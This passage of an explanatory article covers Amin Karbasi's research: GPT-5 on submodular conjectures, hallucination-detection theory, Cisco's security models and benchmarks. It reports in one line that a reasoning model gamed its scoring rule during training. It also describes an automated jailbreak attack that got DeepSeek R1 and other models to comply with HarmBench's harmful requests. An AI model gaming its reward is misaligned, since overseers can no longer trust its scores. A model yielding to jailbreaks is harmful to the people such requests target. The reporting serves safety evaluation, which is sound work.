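| 5. Maximize a weakly submodular score under two constraints at once | An extension of their 2018 algorithm for one constraint | The expected algorithm, with a wrong analysis |

In the second problem, the algorithm runs greedy selection several times and pools the results, so the final set can be several times too large. A number p describes how general the constraint is, with p = 1 for a simple limit of k items. To get within 1% of the best score, the conjecture and GPT-5's bound both require seven runs when p is 1. When p is 2, the conjecture requires five runs and GPT-5's bound requires 12.

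Feldman and Karbasi concluded that GPT-5 had refuted their conjecture. The three news articles disprove it, though a weaker bound alone would not. Any constraint that qualifies for p = 1 also qualifies for p = 99, where the conjecture requires a single run. If the conjecture were true, ordinary greedy selection would therefore always reach 99% of the best score, but with the articles it reaches 83%.

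On the fourth problem, GPT-5 relied on a technique that works only for truly submodular functions. On the fifth, it removed two items at a time from the best set but calculated as if it had removed only one. Both proofs looked convincing until Feldman and Karbasi checked them in detail.

They blamed these failures on the need to combine ideas from different papers. That explanation is doubtful, because GPT-5 also received two papers for the second problem, which it solved. The fifth problem also turned out to be harder than its authors had thought, and they had no proof either. A test of one model on five problems is too small to establish the cause.

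The results were soon out of date. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that by August 2026 language models had resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences on a budget of $50 per conjecture, and that the best models could be expected to resolve about 216 at $200 per conjecture.

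## AI security research at Robust Intelligence and Cisco

At Robust Intelligence, Karbasi turned to studying how language models fail, and he co-wrote work showing that software can automate the search for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Since Cisco bought the company, his research has involved testing other developers' models and building small models for security teams.

### The DeepSeek test

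On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a safety test of R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. The six researchers, from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, included Karbasi and Singer.

Cisco's team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation. The score was the percentage of requests for which an automated attack got the model to comply. The researchers detected refusals with software and checked the successful attacks by hand. The assessment cost less than $50.

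R1 complied with all 50 requests. The attack succeeded against OpenAI's o1 26% of the time and against the remaining models between 36% and 96% of the time, according to SecurityWeek. Gizmodo identified the model at 96% as Meta's Llama 3.1. The prompts were plain harmful requests and the tricks came from the attack software, so Fortune's (2025) description of the prompts as 50 common trick questions is slightly inaccurate.

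Fifty requests are enough to show that R1's safeguards were very weak against this attack. If R1 could have withstood the attack on even 6% of the 400 behaviours, a random sample of 50 would have included at least one refusal more than 95% of the time. But the sample is too small to rank R1 below Llama 3.1, since they differ by only two requests, which could easily be chance. For o1, 13 successful attacks out of 50 are consistent with a true rate of about 16% to 40%, so its lead over the next-best model is uncertain too.

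Cisco also suggested in its post that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, may have compromised R1's safety. The test gives little support for this, since the only other reasoning model tested, a version of o1, did best. A simpler explanation, which one reader offered in the comments, is that DeepSeek put little work into safeguards. Cisco also recommended that businesses buy third-party protection for AI models, which it sells.

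Other Cisco researchers have since questioned this kind of score. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models rank differently when testers use whole conversations as well as single prompts, and warned against basing safety decisions on a single-prompt success rate alone.

### Why detecting hallucinations is hard

A model can also fail without an attacker, by producing fluent statements that are false. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (April 2025), Karbasi, Sous, Omar Montasser and Grigoris Velegkas asked whether a program could learn to detect such statements. The paper lists Yale as Karbasi's affiliation, although he was already working at Cisco. It appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling that year, according to the reference list of *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026).

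Let K be the set of all correct statements and G the set of all statements the model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K. Under this definition, hallucination is a property of the model as a whole, not of any particular answer.

The detector is not given K. It has a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of correct statements, and can check whether a statement is correct in each world and whether the model produces it. It then receives the correct statements of the real world one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats. After each one, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. The guesses can be wrong for a long time, but from some point on they must all be right.

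This can fail, for example, with a staircase that may have any number of steps or go on for ever. Suppose the only statements are "there is a first step", "there is a second step" and so on. The model produces all of these statements, so it hallucinates unless the staircase is endless.

The detector first receives the example "there is a first step" repeatedly. Eventually it has to classify the model as hallucinating, because the staircase may have only one step. The examples then move on to the second step and repeat it until the detector again classifies the model as hallucinating. If this continues through every step, the staircase is endless and the model has produced nothing false, but the detector has been wrong infinitely many times. It fails because correct examples can never rule out the possibility that more statements are true than actually are.

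Karbasi and his co-authors proved that detection is possible exactly when an older problem, language identification, is possible. There a program sees correct examples and has to work out which set on the list they come from. The proof has two directions:

- A program that can identify K can also detect hallucinations. Once it has settled on the right set, it goes through all possible statements in order and looks for one that the model produces but K lacks.
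- A program that can detect hallucinations can also identify K. The examples eventually rule out every candidate set that lacks a correct statement. The program treats each remaining candidate as if it were a model's output and runs the detector on it, which eventually flags the sets that contain too much. The first candidate on the list to pass both checks is K.

Identification is rarely possible. In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that it requires every set on the list to have a finite "fingerprint", a few examples that distinguish it from any smaller set on the list. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, the text patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize, fail this condition. By contrast, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that a program can always learn to generate new correct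 statements. So in some cases a program can learn to make only true statements, but no program can learn to check whether another one does.

One illustration in the paper is wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. The paper states that no detector exists for a list of sets in which the first holds the multiples of 1, the second the multiples of 2, and so on. But the smallest number in each set identifies it, and that number must eventually appear among the examples. A program that always guesses the multiples of the smallest number seen so far will therefore find K.

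Labelled errors remove the difficulty for any list of worlds. If the detector is eventually given every possible statement, marked correct or incorrect, it only has to check whether the model produces any of the incorrect ones. It will eventually find a false statement from any model that hallucinates, and it will never raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. In the staircase example, the first label marking a step as nonexistent settles the question.

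Karbasi and colleagues argue that the negative result should carry over to real models. Their detector has unlimited computing power, clean data and statements that are always clearly true or false, so if it still fails, detection should be harder in practice. The argument is only partly convincing, because their detector's task is also harder than the practical one. It must work for every world on the list and notice a single error anywhere in the model's possible output, while someone running a chatbot would be satisfied with a tool that flags most false answers. Developers also train real detectors on text that contains many falsehoods and corrections.

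The positive result is less useful in practice because it sets no limit on how many labelled errors the detector needs and assumes that every false statement will eventually be labelled. Karbasi and colleagues present it as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The result explains why negative examples can carry information that correct ones lack, but not how well a realistic number of them would work. They left that question open, along with the effect of wrong labels and the easier task of detecting whether the hallucination rate exceeds some threshold.

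### Foundation-sec

Foundation AI's first models were for analysts who investigate security alerts. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) describes Foundation-sec-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 and released in April 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone may download its learned parameters and run it.

According to Converge Digest, Cisco trained it further on five billion tokens, or word fragments, of security text selected from 900 billion. The model runs on one or two Nvidia A100 data-centre chips, and its intended uses include checking alerts, investigating threats and recommending what to do next.

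A version that follows instructions came out in August 2025, with its own *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025). The reasoning version followed in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cisco meant that month's releases to help AI systems work through complex security problems under human oversight. Cisco trained the reasoning version with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The researchers had to add a penalty for badly formatted answers to stop the model from exploiting the scoring rule.

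These models can classify and explain security problems, but they can't search through a company's software. Foundation AI built Antares to do that.

### Antares

Cisco released Antares, a set of three models based on IBM's Granite 4.0 models, on 21 July 2026. They have 350 million, one billion and three billion parameters. Each model receives a general description of a type of flaw from the public CWE catalogue and read-only access to a program's source code. It searches the code with ordinary text commands, reads promising files and lists the ones it classifies as vulnerable. It doesn't repair the files or identify particular lines.

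*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of training. The model first imitated worked examples, of which about 72% were on security reasoning, 15% were records of searches through code, and the rest were general research tasks. In the second stage, it attempted each search several times, and a program scored the attempts, partly by comparing the submitted files with the known vulnerable ones. Training then made the behaviour in the better attempts more likely. Karbasi is the last of the paper's eleven authors.

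The team tested Antares on VLoc Bench, the team's own benchmark, which has 500 tasks from 290 real software projects. Each model could use up to 15 commands per task before submitting its answer. The main score, File F1, combines precision, the share of submitted files that are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable files that the model finds. If a task has two vulnerable files and a model submits four files, including one of the two, its precision is 0.25, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.33.

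| System | Parameters | File F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | undisclosed | 0.229 | 0.310 | 0.221 |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.221 |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.224 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 0.186 | 0.226 | 0.186 |
| Antares-350M | 350 million | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| Semgrep, a rule-based scanner | none | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.155 |

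Before this training, the Granite models scored almost zero. Imitation raised the largest model's score to 0.198, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 0.223. The two smaller models learned to search widely and submit more files, while the largest learned to read more of the code first and submit fewer.

The scores are high for models of this size but low in absolute terms. Even the best systems missed more than three quarters of the vulnerable files on average. Results depended heavily on project size. Antares-1B scored 0.843 on projects smaller than 100 kilobytes, but only 20 of the 500 tasks were that small. GPT-5.5 did better than Antares on the 223 tasks with projects over ten megabytes.

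Antares also had an advantage because it trained with the same tools and the same kind of command limit that the benchmark uses, while the other models had to adapt to them. GPT-5 scored 0.048, half the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so the ranking probably reflects more than skill at reading code. Cisco (2026) reported that Antares also held up on two benchmarks built by others, but gave no scores in its summary. Leading AI agents also struggle on *FaultLoc*, a separate benchmark of 900 vulnerabilities. They receive a bug report and an input that triggers the fault, but their answers overlapped with only 40% of the faulty lines.

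A more serious gap is that every project in the test contained the flaw the model was looking for. VLoc Bench has a second part that measures false alarms on repaired code, but Vijay and colleagues did not run it. A company that scans its code after every change will mostly be scanning for flaws that aren't there, so a high false alarm rate could make the tool useless.

Cisco released only the two smaller models. It kept Antares-3B for its own products, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting* (2026), and said it would check that people downloading the others were defenders. Constantin (2026), in *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*, explains both decisions by noting that a tool that finds flaws is also useful to attackers. The vetting fits poorly with the idea of open weights, because the models' Apache 2.0 licence lets people pass copies on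 and Cisco controls only who gets the first copy.

Cisco also reports in its documentation for *antares-350m*, the smallest Antares model, that it did not train the model to refuse harmful requests or test it on HarmBench. Cisco explains that Antares works inside a restricted environment and isn't a chatbot, so the safeguards belong in the surrounding system. That is reasonable for such a narrow model. Some readers had defended R1 in much the same way, arguing that developers could add their own safeguards to an open model, but this defence is weaker for R1 because DeepSeek also offered it to the public as a chatbot.

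### Sec-ACE

On 2 December 2026 Foundation AI released a much broader benchmark. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 tasks for AI agents, which work in isolated test environments with files, tools and sometimes running services. "Capture the flag" tasks are competition puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text.

| Type of task | Number | Scoring | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
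| Capture the flag | 850 | Exact match with the hidden text | GPT-6 Cyber, 78.9% |
| Attacks on vulnerable test systems | 229 | Hidden text or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber, 86.9% |
| Investigations of intrusions | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5, 76.6% |
| Repairs of real vulnerabilities | 178 | A language model judges the repair | Claude Fable 5.1, 74.7% |

The scores cover 28 models as of 10 November, according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026). No model led in every type of task. Ten have no results for the offensive tasks, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or don't offer the models for them. Those ten have seven of the eight best investigation scores. GPT-6 Cyber therefore leads 17 other models on the offensive tasks, but that comparison leaves out some of the strongest models.

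Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, adds that the best models answered only 64.3% of the questions about hunting for threats in Windows activity records. He reports that the models' average cost per capture-the-flag task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model, solved 63.4% of the tasks, more than any of the three most expensive models.

The repair scores are the least certain. A language model judges whether each repair works, and it can make mistakes. As a check, Yang and Karbasi also report whether the repaired program passes its developers' own tests. With 178 tasks, the margin of error on the top score is about six percentage points. Another weakness is that solutions to the puzzles may be in the models' training data, since the puzzles come from competitions held between 2023 and 2026 and contestants often publish their solutions.

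### The case for small models

Karbasi has argued publicly that security teams don't need a giant model for every job. In Cisco's announcement of Antares, he wrote that small models cost less to run and let an organization keep sensitive code on its own computers. He expected universities, public institutions and small security teams to benefit most, with open weights giving them something to build on. He told Axios that Antares would find "security needles in the haystack of your repository". In September 2026 he and a colleague, Didier Chapoteau, made the same case in a webinar. The announcement, Cisco's *AI Models, Right-Sized for Security* (2026), also lists speed among the advantages.

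Cost is his strongest point. Antares-3B finished all 500 VLoc Bench tasks in about 15 minutes for less than $1 of rented computing, while GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141. The difference is only 28 cents per search, but companies repeat these searches constantly. A team that checks for 50 types of flaw after each of 20 code changes a day would run 1,000 searches daily, costing about $2 with Antares or $282 with GPT-5.5. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of Antares, because it assumes that the rented chip is never idle.

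Privacy is an argument for open weights in a model of any size, since a company could also run GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A smaller model needs less hardware. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fill the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each, while Antares-1B fits on a laptop.

The claim about quality is weaker. In its July 2026 summary, Foundation AI stated as a general rule that a small model trained for the task beats a giant general one. But on VLoc Bench, Antares-3B only matched GPT-5.5, and the version that outsiders can download did slightly worse. No VLoc Bench scores have been published for the newer GPT-6 Cyber, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, so Antares may already be well behind. GPT-6 Luna's results at 6 cents a task suggest that large developers' cheaper models are also reducing the cost advantage, although customers still have to send those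 developers their data.

Cisco itself uses the largest models for harder work. Axios reported in *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) that about 50 organizations using Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that Cisco had scanned 1.8 billion lines of its own code in eight weeks with a system that combined several models. Narcisi (2026) reported in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that Cisco added Claude Mythos to its commercial red-teaming product in November. This evidence is consistent with using small models for frequent, narrow checks and large ones for open-ended searches, which is close to the webinar's more modest claim that teams don't need a large model "for every use case".

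Karbasi's published views on AI safety are mostly about this kind of practical security. The DeepSeek post, which names him as one of the researchers, called for rigorous security testing during AI development. The six articles on his Cisco author page are about models, search tools and security tests. No interview with him or signed statement by him on catastrophic AI risk, alignment or regulation turned up, though he may have spoken about them elsewhere.
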